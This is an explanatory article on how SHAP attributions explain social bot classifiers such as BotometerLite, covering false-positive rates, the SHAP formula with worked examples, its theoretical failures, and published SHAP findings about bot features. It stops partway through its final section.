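# SHAP explanations of bot classifiers: how reliable they are and whether they help human reviewers

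## What does a bot classifier look at, and why do people review its decisions?

A bot classifier is a program that estimates whether software runs a social media account, based on measured properties of the account. It gives each account a single score without explaining it. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method that uses an idea from game theory to divide the score among the properties that went into it, such as a low follower count or digits in the account name. These explanations may be too unstable to rely on, and they may not help the people who decide what to do about suspicious accounts.

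A social bot is a social media account that software controls at least in part. Many are harmless, such as one that imitates Big Ben by tweeting every hour (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019, *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*). The troublesome ones pose as people, for example to push a political message or inflate a paying customer's follower count. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed working definition of a bot. Many accounts mix manual and automated posting, and even experienced researchers struggle to sort them. This matters because a classifier learns from accounts that somebody has already labelled "bot" or "human", and an error reported in a study means that the classifier's output differed from one of those labels.

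### Twenty features

An account feature is a measured property of an account that the classifier takes as input. Botometer, a widely used public detector from Indiana University, computed more than 1,000 of them, which required an account's latest 200 tweets and recent mentions by other users. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2020) describes a much smaller model, later released as BotometerLite, that needs only the profile data Twitter supplied with every account and every tweet. This made it faster, because Twitter's limits allowed 8.6 million profile lookups a day, compared with 43,200 accounts a day for the full Botometer.

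| Type | Features |
|---|---|
| Raw counts (5) | tweets posted; followers; friends (accounts it follows); favourites (tweets it has liked); public lists that include it |
| Rates (5) | each of those counts divided by the account's age in hours |
| Ratio (1) | followers divided by friends |
| Name and description (6) | length of the screen name; digits in the screen name; likelihood of the screen name; length of the display name; digits in the display name; length of the profile description |
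| Yes/no profile flags (3) | default profile design; background image in use; verified account |

The list doesn't include account age, although the rates depend on it. Yang and colleagues left it out because age partly reflects when researchers collected a dataset rather than how bots behave, and because adding it made the model worse.

The likelihood of the screen name is there to pick up random strings. From more than 2 million screen names the team estimated how common each of the 3,969 possible pairs of neighbouring characters is (Twitter permits 63 different characters, and 63 squared is 3,969). For a name of $n$ characters, whose neighbouring pairs have likelihoods $p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}$, the feature is their geometric mean:

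$$L = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_{n-1})^{1/(n-1)}$$

Something like "xq7Zk_9w" gets a low value and "annasmith" a high one.

Many of the twenty features are correlated, meaning that one partly predicts another. For example, follower growth rate is follower count divided by account age, so among accounts of exactly the same age, the two features carry identical information. Extra digits in a screen name also tend to make it longer and less likely. Correlation does little harm to accuracy, since the classifier can use either feature and make much the same prediction, but it makes it harder to tell which feature was responsible.

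The table has no tweet text, times of day for posts, or links between accounts. BotometerLite will therefore miss a group of accounts that act together but look ordinary individually, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

### From features to a flag

BotometerLite is a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree classifies an account through a series of yes/no tests, such as whether it has fewer than 50 followers and, if so, whether it has more than 1,000 friends. In a random forest, each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training accounts, with a random subset of the features available at each test, and the trees then vote. Gradient-boosted trees, the other common design, are trained one after another. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up all their outputs and converts the total to a score between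 0 and 1. Both designs work well when a feature's effect depends on other features. A person can follow one small tree from top to bottom but would struggle to follow a hundred large ones, so a method like SHAP is useful for explaining the model's decisions.

The bot score is the classifier's output for an account, usually between 0 (human-like) and 1 (bot-like). In a random forest it is the fraction of trees that vote "bot", so with BotometerLite's 100 trees, a score of 0.37 means that 37 trees voted "bot". Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, report that Botometer's users very commonly misread such a score as a 37% chance that the account is a bot. Later versions of the Botometer website showed a scale from 0 to 5 instead.

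Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an account as a probable bot, and there is no natural value for it. For BotometerLite, the threshold that best balanced catching bots with not flagging humans was 0.48 on accounts from the training datasets and 0.32 on accounts from datasets not used in training. An account with a score of 0.40 would be flagged only under the lower threshold.

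Scores in that middle region are common. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed Botometer's server logs from September 2020 to June 2023 and isolated 834,749 accounts that members of the public had been suspicious enough to look up. By convention, people read scores up to 0.2 as confidently human and scores from 0.8 as confidently bot. On their first check, 31.5% of the accounts fell in the human band and 16.5% in the bot band. The remaining 52% fell in between, where even a reader who trusted the score would have had no clear answer.

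### Why half the flags can be wrong

A false positive is a human account that the classifier flags as a bot. Even a classifier that scores well in tests can produce more false positives than correct flags, because humans outnumber bots.

Take an invented platform with 100,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots. The classifier catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the humans. There are 5,000 bots, so it flags 4,500 of them correctly. There are 95,000 humans, so it flags 4,750 of them by mistake. Of 9,250 flags in total, slightly more than half are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the same answer as a probability:

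$$P(\text{bot} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.49$$

With the same classifier, 76% of flags are correct if 15% of the accounts are bots, but only 15% are correct if 1% of the accounts are bots. How likely a flag is to be correct therefore depends heavily on the share of bots, which is not part of the classifier and which nobody knows precisely.

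Botometer's developers knew this, and in version 3, released in 2018, they added a second number that applies Bayes' rule to the score. It assumes that 15% of accounts are bots, the upper end of a 2017 estimate of 9–15% for active Twitter accounts. Yang and colleagues, describing that version, note that a batch of already suspicious accounts would call for a higher assumed share. A platform could also raise its threshold, which would reduce false flags but let more bots through.

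*The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) is the best-known measurement of the problem. It tested version 3 of the full Botometer, rather than BotometerLite, in the spring of 2019, so its results are historical. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, the bots were largely accounts that openly declare themselves to be bots, and a further set of accounts came from Botometer's own training data. They deliberately picked clear cases because they expected a detector to do better on these than on ordinary Twitter accounts.

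They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used. In the combined data, the classifier missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were human. These figures imply that wrongly flagging only about 2.5% of the humans was enough to produce that share of false flags. With German politicians as the human accounts, 76% of the flags were false.

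None of these percentages is an error rate for Twitter as a whole, because the 15% is an assumption and hobby bots that announce themselves differ from bots built to deceive. Botometer's creators also objected that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser manually checked the 27 politicians' accounts that had scored above 0.76. One politician had linked her Facebook page so that her posts also appeared on Twitter, and most of the other accounts had hardly been active. That seems a good answer to the objection, and it suggests why the classifier made mistakes, since a nearly inactive account gives it little data.

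Some accounts' scores also crossed the 0.76 threshold during the three months, so whether they were flagged depended on the day they were checked. This happened to 27.2% of the newly collected bots, 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser concluded that Botometer should be one step in a process that humans carry out, and they advised researchers to check by hand, where possible, every account that it classifies as a bot.

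### What still runs in 2026

The version of Botometer used in that study is no longer available, because it needed fresh data from Twitter for every check. Twitter had long been fairly open with such data. Bastos's *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* describes the search, streaming and academic interfaces that the company offered before Elon Musk bought it in late 2022. In 2023 the company, soon to be renamed X, ended free access to its API, the interface through which programs request data. According to Elmas, public checks on Botometer fell from roughly 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July.

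Its successor, Botometer X, is mainly an archive. It returns scores computed in advance with BotometerLite from data that predate June 2023, according to the notes to *botometer*, a software package from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Users can also calculate new scores if they supply the account data themselves, according to the catalogue entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*. An account opened in 2025 therefore has no archived score, and a researcher has to obtain its profile to calculate one. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* lists two sister tools as unavailable: BotAmp, which compared bot activity in two sets of tweets, and BotSlayer, which looked for coordinated accounts.

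X still documents an API that returns fields such as an account's creation date and profile description, but universities have difficulty getting access they can afford. In January 2024, Yang and colleagues saw a possible remedy in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to provide data to researchers, but they were uncertain whether researchers would actually get what they needed. Older collections remain usable because each tweet is stored with a copy of its author's profile at the time, which is all BotometerLite needs. However, these collections only show what bots were like during the period they cover.

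### The reviewer's decision

A reviewer is a person who decides what to do about a case that a model has flagged. When the case is an account, the reviewer can act on it (suspend it, label it, or drop it from a research sample), dismiss the flag, or look for more evidence.

Which choice is right depends on the probability that the account is a bot and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Call the cost of acting against a human $C_{\text{wrong}}$ and the cost of leaving a bot alone $C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is the better bet when the probability $p$ satisfies

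$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If suspending a real person is four times as bad as sparing a bot, a reviewer should be at least 80% confident that an account is a bot before suspending it. On the invented platform, a flagged account has on average a 49% chance of being a bot. People also disagree about which error is worse. In a 2018 survey by Yang and colleagues of 731 visitors to the Botometer website, occasional users worried more about humans misclassified as bots, and frequent users worried more about missed bots. Occasional users may be checking their own accounts, while frequent users may be advertisers counting a celebrity's fake followers. The respondents chose to take part, so the split may not hold among professional reviewers.

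More evidence usually exists, and much of it lies outside the classifier's inputs. Botometer let visitors dispute a verdict and give reasons, and Elmas classified 5,710 of these responses. Among people who judged an account to be part human and part bot, 26.6% cited coordination with other accounts. A few people who called an account a bot described scripted private messages. A classifier that processes public profiles one at a time can't use either kind of evidence. But at five minutes a case, checking the 9,250 flags on the invented platform would take reviewers about 770 hours, so anything that directs them to the flags most likely to be wrong is appealing.

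An explanation of the score might do that. It could also serve people other than the reviewer, but it would then have to meet different standards. A developer uses explanations to debug the model. If the BotometerLite team had kept account age as a feature, and explanations had attributed much of the score to it, that would have been a sign that the model had learned patterns in how the data was collected. A suspended account holder wants a justification they can understand and contest. An explanation such as "your ratio of followers to friends added 0.12" may be accurate without identifying a breach of any rule.

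The reviewer needs help with the case at hand, and this is the use for which it is least safe to assume that SHAP is valuable. Suppose an account scores 0.71 and the explanation attributes most of that score to a screen name that ends in a long run of digits. Twitter itself generated such names for new users, and Elmas found them on 8.8% of the accounts in a general sample of active users. A reviewer who doesn't know this may take the digits as confirmation that the account is a bot, instead of discounting the flag.

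Botometer offered an early version of such help. Version 3 showed an overall score and six subscores for classes of features such as timing, content and network, so that users could see what had contributed to the overall score. Each subscore came from a separate model that used only its own class of features, so a user could see that an account's timing looked bot-like, but not how much timing had contributed to the overall score.

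## How does SHAP divide a bot score among account features?

SHAP compares a classifier's score for one account with an average score and gives each feature a share of the difference. These shares add up to the whole difference, whereas Botometer's six subscores came from separate models and didn't have to add up to the overall score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and took its rule for dividing the difference from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's work in the early 1950s.

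Shapley devised a way to share out a payoff that several players had earned together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution depends on who else is there. For example, a van driver adds nothing on a day when nobody packs the van. Shapley's solution is to imagine the employees arriving one at a time, record how much the profit rises as each one arrives, and average each person's contribution over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP, the employees are account features and the profit is the bot score.

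### The score when only some features are known

The value function, written $v(S)$, corresponds to the company's profit. It is the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known.

A bot classifier can't run with blanks, so the software fills in the unknown features from background data, which is a sample of other accounts. Suppose follower count is the only known feature. The software makes one copy of the account for each background account, keeps the real follower count, and takes every other feature from the background account. It then runs the classifier on all these hybrids and averages the scores. With $n$ background accounts $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(n)}$ and a classifier $f$, this is

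$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} f\left(x_S,\; b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\right)$$

where $x_S$ stands for the account's own values for the features in $S$, and $b^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ for the $k$th background account's values for all the others. (This is marginal SHAP; conditional SHAP fills in only values that are likely given the known ones.) If $S$ is empty, the result is the classifier's average score on the background data, which is the baseline. If $S$ contains every feature, the result is the account's actual score.

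### The formula

The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $F$ is the full set of features and $d$ is how many there are.
- $F \setminus \{i\}$ is that set without feature $i$, and the sum runs over every set $S$ that can be formed from it, including the empty one.
- $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$.
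- $S \cup \{i\}$ is $S$ with feature $i$ added, so the square bracket is the change in expected score when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$.
- An exclamation mark means a factorial, for example $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$, with $0! = 1$.

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before it, $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the ones after it, and $d!$ orders altogether.

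### A worked account

Take an invented account that is two weeks old, follows 2,100 others, has 35 followers, and has eight digits at the end of its screen name. An invented classifier uses three features: friends growth rate (A), followers count (B) and digits in the screen name (C). The friends growth rate is 2,100 divided by 336 hours, or 6.25 an hour. Suppose the value function comes out as follows:

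| Known features | Expected score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| A | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 |
| C | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.35 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

The baseline is 0.20 and the account scores 0.80, so there is a difference of 0.60 to divide. Three features can arrive in six orders. For A, the calculation is:

| Known before A | Score before | Score after | Gain | Orders out of 6 |
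|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2 |

A comes first in two of the six orders (ABC and ACB) and last in two (BCA and CBA), which is why those gains count double:

$$\phi_A = \frac{2(0.20) + 0.30 + 0.25 + 2(0.45)}{6} = \frac{1.85}{6} \approx 0.308$$

The same steps give

$$\phi_B = \frac{2(0.10) + 0.20 + 0.10 + 2(0.30)}{6} \approx 0.183, \qquad \phi_C = \frac{2(0.05) + 0.10 + 0.05 + 2(0.20)}{6} \approx 0.108$$

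Before rounding, the three values sum to exactly 0.60.

The single value 0.308 doesn't show that A's gain ranges from 0.20 to 0.45. Fast following raises the bot score more when the classifier also uses the account's low follower count and digit-filled name. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own contribution from its joint contribution with each other feature. For this account, the features' own contributions are 0.183, 0.083 and 0.033, which add up to 0.30. The other 0.30 comes from pairs of features, and ordinary SHAP values split each pair's joint effect equally between the two.

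### What the division guarantees

Three properties follow from the formula. Additivity means that an account's SHAP values sum to its score minus the baseline. Symmetry means that two features get equal values if they add the same amount to every set of other features. The dummy property means that a feature that adds nothing to any set gets a value of zero.

Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list, and the important item on it is consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set, the feature's value must not go down. A method that considers only one order can violate this. Lundberg and colleagues give an example with two small models of disease risk. Model A gives a risk of 80 to people with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for a cough. An older method follows the order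 of the tests in the tree, and Model A tests for fever first while Model B tests for cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, that method gives cough 40 points in Model A and 25 in Model B, although cough matters more in Model B. SHAP averages over both orders and gives cough 30 points in Model A and 35 in Model B.

They also showed Model A to 34 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches SHAP's. This is mild evidence that people find SHAP's division natural when two features are perfectly symmetrical, but it isn't evidence that they can use it to make better decisions.

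Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy their list of properties, and people often cite this as a reason to prefer SHAP. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof doesn't determine which value function to use, and that choice affects the result. Two analysts who fill in unknown features differently can get different SHAP values for the same account, even though both sets of values satisfy every property.

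### Why nobody computes it directly

Each feature is either in a set or not, so $d$ features form $2^d$ sets. Three features form eight sets, one for each row in the table above. BotometerLite's twenty features form 1,048,576 sets, and with 100 background accounts the classifier would have to run about 105 million times to explain one account. The full Botometer has more than 1,000 features, so its number of sets has over 300 digits.

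KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, works with any classifier and evaluates only a sample of the sets. It treats the problem as a regression. It looks for values $\phi_i$ such that the baseline plus the values of the known features comes as close as possible to $v(S)$ across the sampled sets, while giving each set the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the values to add up correctly.

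This gives the right answer for the invented account. With three features, all six remaining sets have the same weight. A's contribution is 0.20 based on the set containing only A and 0.45 based on the set that lacks only A, for an average of 0.325. The corresponding averages are 0.20 for B and 0.125 for C. The three averages add up to 0.65, which is 0.05 too much, so the regression subtracts a third of the excess from each, which gives 0.308 for A, 0.183 for B and 0.108 for C.

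With twenty features, a set of one or nineteen features has a weight of 0.05, while a set of ten has a weight of about one millionth. KernelSHAP is therefore far more likely to sample any given very small or very large set than any given mid-sized one. Because the sample is random, two runs on the same account give slightly different values. When Chen and colleagues compared sampling schemes, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs every sampled set with its complement converged fastest on models with 10 and 79 features, but other schemes did better on a model with 280.

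### TreeSHAP

Most bot classifiers that people explain with SHAP are made of decision trees, which allow a shortcut that avoids sampling feature sets. Lundberg and colleagues noticed that the output at the end of a branch depends only on the tests along that branch. A branch with ten tests involves at most ten features, however many the classifier has. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of the possible feature sets of each size would reach each end point, because the Shapley weights depend on set size. The SHAP values for a whole forest are the sum of the values for its trees, or the average if the forest averages its trees.

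For $T$ trees with at most $L$ end points each, a maximum depth of $D$ and $M$ features, the computation falls from order $TL2^M$ to order $TLD^2$. With 20 features and a maximum depth of 10, $2^M$ is about a million, while $D^2$ is 100. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction took 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

TreeSHAP has two modes, which treat unknown features differently. The path-dependent mode needs no background data. When it reaches a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training accounts went each way. The interventional mode uses background data as described earlier, and its running time grows with the number of background accounts.

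A small invented tree shows how the two can give different results. The tree first checks whether an account is following others at a fast rate. If it is, the tree gives a score of 0.90 if the account has fewer than 50 followers and 0.30 if it doesn't. Suppose the software treats the account's fast following as known and its follower count as unknown. Among the fast-following training accounts, 80% have fewer than 50 followers, compared with 50% of all accounts.

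$$v_{\text{path-dependent}} = 0.8(0.90) + 0.2(0.30) = 0.78$$

$$v_{\text{interventional}} = 0.5(0.90) + 0.5(0.30) = 0.60$$

According to Chen and colleagues, TreeSHAP's interventional mode computes marginal SHAP exactly for a given set of background accounts, while its path-dependent mode gives a biased approximation of conditional SHAP. Readers of a bot classifier study therefore need to know which TreeSHAP mode it used.

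### Probability or log-odds

A SHAP value has the same units as the model output it helps explain. For BotometerLite, a value of 0.10 normally means ten percentage points of the trees' vote.

With gradient-boosted trees, TreeSHAP often explains the trees' total output before it is converted to a score. This output is usually in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a score of $p$, as in an example by Lundberg and colleagues that predicts whether people earn at least $50,000. A SHAP value of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73 but a score of 0.05 only to 0.13. Because the effect depends on the starting score, nobody can convert log-odds values to percentage points one feature at a time. A reviewer who sees "+1.0" on a chart without units can't tell what it means for the score.

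### Reading the charts

A chart for a single account shows one bar per feature, usually with the longest at the top. For the worked account it would look like this:

```
baseline 0.20, account score 0.80

friends growth rate       ███████████████  +0.308
followers count           █████████        +0.183
digits in screen name     █████            +0.108
```

Bars for features that raise the score are conventionally red and point right, and bars for features that lower it are blue and point left. If this account also had a long profile description that the classifier associated with humans, the chart would have a fourth bar, pointing left, and the score would still equal the baseline plus all the bars. Some versions of the chart lay the bars end to end from the baseline to the score. The running totals along the way are easy to mistake for the expected score given only the features included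 so far. After the first bar, for friends growth rate, the total is 0.508, but the expected score when only that feature is known is 0.40. The two differ because each bar averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added.

Reviewers may see the model's score and a few written reasons alongside the SHAP bar chart, as fraud analysts did in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). The written reasons were generated from the SHAP values.

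A summary plot shows many accounts at once. Each feature has a row, and each account appears as one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature's own value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many accounts have similar SHAP values. Suppose the row for digits in the screen name had a thick clump of blue dots just left of zero and a thin tail of red dots far to the right. This would mean that having few digits lowers most accounts' scores slightly, while having many digits raises a few accounts' scores a lot. Lundberg and colleagues found a pattern like this in a model of 20-year mortality, where blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people who had high blood pressure.

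The summary plot lists features by global ranking, meaning their average absolute SHAP value across accounts. This can place a feature low on the plot even if it is decisive for a few accounts. If a feature contributes 0.40 for 5% of accounts and nothing for the rest, its average is 0.02, so it ranks below a feature that contributes 0.03 for every account. A reviewer who relied on the plot to check one of those 5% would underestimate the feature's importance for that account.

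### What a SHAP value does not say

The 0.308 for friends growth rate is that feature's share of the difference between two scores. It doesn't mean that the account has a 31% chance of being a bot, or that 31% of fast-following accounts are bots. The scores aren't probabilities either. SHAP divides a wrong score in the same way as a correct one, so the bars would be exactly the same if the account belonged to an enthusiastic new user.

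Subtracting a feature's SHAP value from the score also doesn't show what the account would score with an ordinary value for that feature. In the table of expected scores, when B and C are known and A, the friends growth rate, is filled in from the background data, the expected score is 0.35, well below BotometerLite's threshold of 0.48. Subtracting 0.308 from 0.80 instead gives 0.492, which would suggest that the account would stay flagged even with an ordinary growth rate. The 0.35 is itself an average over many possible growth rates, so it doesn't show what the score would be if the rate fell from 6.25 an hour to, say, 5.

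Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They consider someone who sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a given case, for example that raising the feature would raise the score or that it would lower it. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is additive and that, when a model is just a sum of separate functions of single features, gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP is one of these methods. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then any rule for making the decision satisfies

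$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is how often the rule is guaranteed to be right when one hypothesis is true, and specificity is how often it is guaranteed to be right when the other is true. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The idea behind the proof can be shown with a classifier that uses only one feature. The feature's SHAP value is then the account's score minus the average score on the background data. Suppose two models both give an account a score of 0.60, but near this account, the score rises with the feature in one model and falls in the other. The average also depends on how each model scores accounts far from this one, so those scores can be adjusted until the average is 0.30 in both models. The SHAP value is then 0.30 in both, and you can't tell from it which way the score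 would move if the feature increased slightly.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about every model. Someone who knows that a classifier is linear, for example, can infer its local behaviour from SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume continuous features and piecewise linear functions, which suit neural networks, whereas decision trees produce step functions. I don't think that difference matters much, because the one-feature argument works just as well with step functions.

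They also tested how often the problem arises in practice. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see which direction raised the output. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying that direction. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better, but not reliably. None of the experiments involved tree models or bot detection, so the size of the problem for bot classifiers is unknown.

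Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. With twenty features, this takes little computation. However, it only shows how the score responds to changes in the classifier's inputs. The owner of the invented account can't reduce its friends growth rate without changing other features. Unfollowing 1,000 people would also change its friends count and its ratio of followers to friends, so a realistic test has to change all of these together.

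*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022), by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, proves that for some continuous models no attribution method, even one designed to advise people on what to change, can always point towards a change that works and also vary smoothly from case to case. Two nearly identical accounts may need opposite changes, so the advice must either change abruptly between them or be wrong for one of them.

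### Can a feature with a value of zero still decide the score?

SHAP can give an irrelevant feature a larger value than a relevant one, according to Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and a later journal article, *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024). Both papers define relevance using sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. Such a set is a minimal explanation if dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

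The clearest example comes from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. With its numbers rescaled to look like bot scores and two of the yes/no profile flags as features, it goes like this:

| Default profile design | Background image in use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.70 |
| yes | no | 0.70 |
| no | yes | 0.90 |
| no | no | 0.10 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the baseline is 0.60. The account in the first row has the default design, so it scores 0.70 whatever its background image. SHAP averages each feature's effect over both orders in which the features can be added. Adding the design first raises the expected score from 0.60 to 0.70, while adding it second lowers the expected score from 0.80 to 0.70, so its SHAP value is zero. The background image adds 0.20 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.10.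 A reviewer looking at the bar chart would conclude that the background image raised this account's score and the design didn't matter, when the reverse is true.

The dummy property doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out credit for features that never matter. The background image does matter for accounts without the default design, and SHAP includes those accounts whenever it treats the design as unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the inclusion of sets of features that should not count.

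One objection is that SHAP and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that if a crucial feature can get a value of zero, it is hard to see how the values could be interpreted without misleading people. It adds that earlier advocates of Shapley values explicitly said that zero means no influence. I think both sides have a point. The zero in the example correctly shows how the expected score changes, on average, as features become known. But a reviewer who wants to know what the score depends on is asking a different question, and nothing on the chart indicates the difference.

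Marques-Silva and colleagues, who once criticised SHAP more broadly, now attribute its problems to the usual value function rather than to Shapley's formula. They propose replacing that function with one based on logical guarantees instead of expected scores. They still advise against using existing SHAP software where rigour matters most.

Researchers don't yet know how often a real bot classifier would behave like the example. The original proofs cover only classifiers with yes/no inputs and outputs, and they treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is far from true of social media accounts. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to any number of such inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends it to models with numerical outputs, including ones whose output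 can't change abruptly. These results prove that arbitrarily many models have the problem, but they don't establish what share of trained models have it.

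## What have SHAP analyses of bot classifiers found, and do they describe bots or datasets?

Published SHAP analyses have mostly found that bot classifiers give higher scores to new accounts that add friends quickly, attract few followers and appear on few public lists. This is good evidence of how the classifiers work but much weaker evidence of how bots behave, because the labelled accounts often came from unusual sources, and a classifier can do well by learning to tell those sources apart.

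### What the analyses report

Yang and colleagues included a SHAP summary plot in their paper on BotometerLite. Long screen names, high friends counts and fast friends growth raised the bot score. Verification, large numbers of followers or favourites, fast favourites growth and a high ratio of followers to friends lowered it. They took this as confirmation that bots readily add friends but attract fewer followers. They also found that a low favourites count usually raises the score, but less so if the account is gaining followers quickly.

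In *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (Shevtsov, Tzagkarakis and colleagues, 2021), list memberships ranked first among the features of a model that classified accounts tweeting about the 2020 US election. The model used the 228 most useful of 335 features, which included posting times, popular words and retweet links between accounts. Bots tended to be on no lists. For their age, they also had fewer favourites and more friends than normal accounts.

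Arikkat, Vinod and colleagues (2023), in *Can Twitter Be Used to Acquire Reliable Alerts Against Novel Cyber Attacks?*, examined how many of the accounts that share warnings about malware and phishing are automated. SHAP showed that account age and the retweet ratio (the share of an account's posts that are retweets) had the most influence in their model. LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that case, also ranked both features among the most important for individual accounts. This agreement supports SHAP's description of the model, but it doesn't tell us anything about bots, because both methods were explaining the same classifier.

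In *Why a bot is undetectable?* (2024), Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues analysed a model trained on TwiBot-20, a public benchmark dataset. Being verified lowered an account's bot score. Having many friends raised it, as did using many links, hashtags or mentions per tweet.

Two other studies explain models that predict suspension instead of automation. *I'll be back* (Kapoor, Jain and colleagues, 2021) used accounts that tweeted during India's 2019 general election. It compared normal accounts, suspended accounts, and "restored" accounts, which Twitter had suspended and later reinstated. Account age and the retweet ratio had the largest effects in all three pairwise comparisons. *Russo-Ukrainian War* (Shevtsov, Kontogiorgakis and colleagues, 2023) found that suspended accounts were young, posted a lot for their age and added friends quickly.

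| Subject | Labelled accounts | Source of the labels | Model | Result on similar accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotometerLite | about 8,000 bots, 10,600 humans | five public datasets | random forest, 20 features | AUC 0.98 |
| US election | 4,569 bots, 7,267 normal | two other detectors, plus Twitter suspensions | gradient-boosted trees, 228 features | AUC 0.98, F1 0.92 |
| Cyber-threat warnings | 16,301 bots, 81,161 humans | one other detector | gradient-boosted trees, 46 features | F1 0.91 |
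| TwiBot-20 | 640 bots, 543 humans in the test set | the benchmark | random forest, profile and tweet features | accuracy 82% |
| Indian election | 55,301 suspended, 100,000 normal | Twitter suspensions | gradient-boosted trees, 46 features | F1 0.84 |
| War in Ukraine | 37,195 suspended, as many normal | Twitter suspensions | classifier with 197 features | AUC 0.95, F1 0.88 |

F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bots that the classifier catches, and a perfect classifier gets 1. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, with ties counting as half:

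$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{bot}} > s_{\text{human}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{bot}} = s_{\text{human}})$$

A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The results in the table don't show which model is best, since each team tested on different accounts and some teams' accounts were easier to classify.

### Age, followers, friends and lists

Account age is a leading feature in the threat-warning model and in both suspension studies. Yang and colleagues deliberately left age out of BotometerLite, so it has no SHAP value there, and its absence from the plot doesn't contradict the other findings. The model for the US election also lacks age as a separate feature, although both it and BotometerLite use rates that depend on age. Lopez-Joya and colleagues did compute age but don't mention it among the features that stood out, which is harder to explain.

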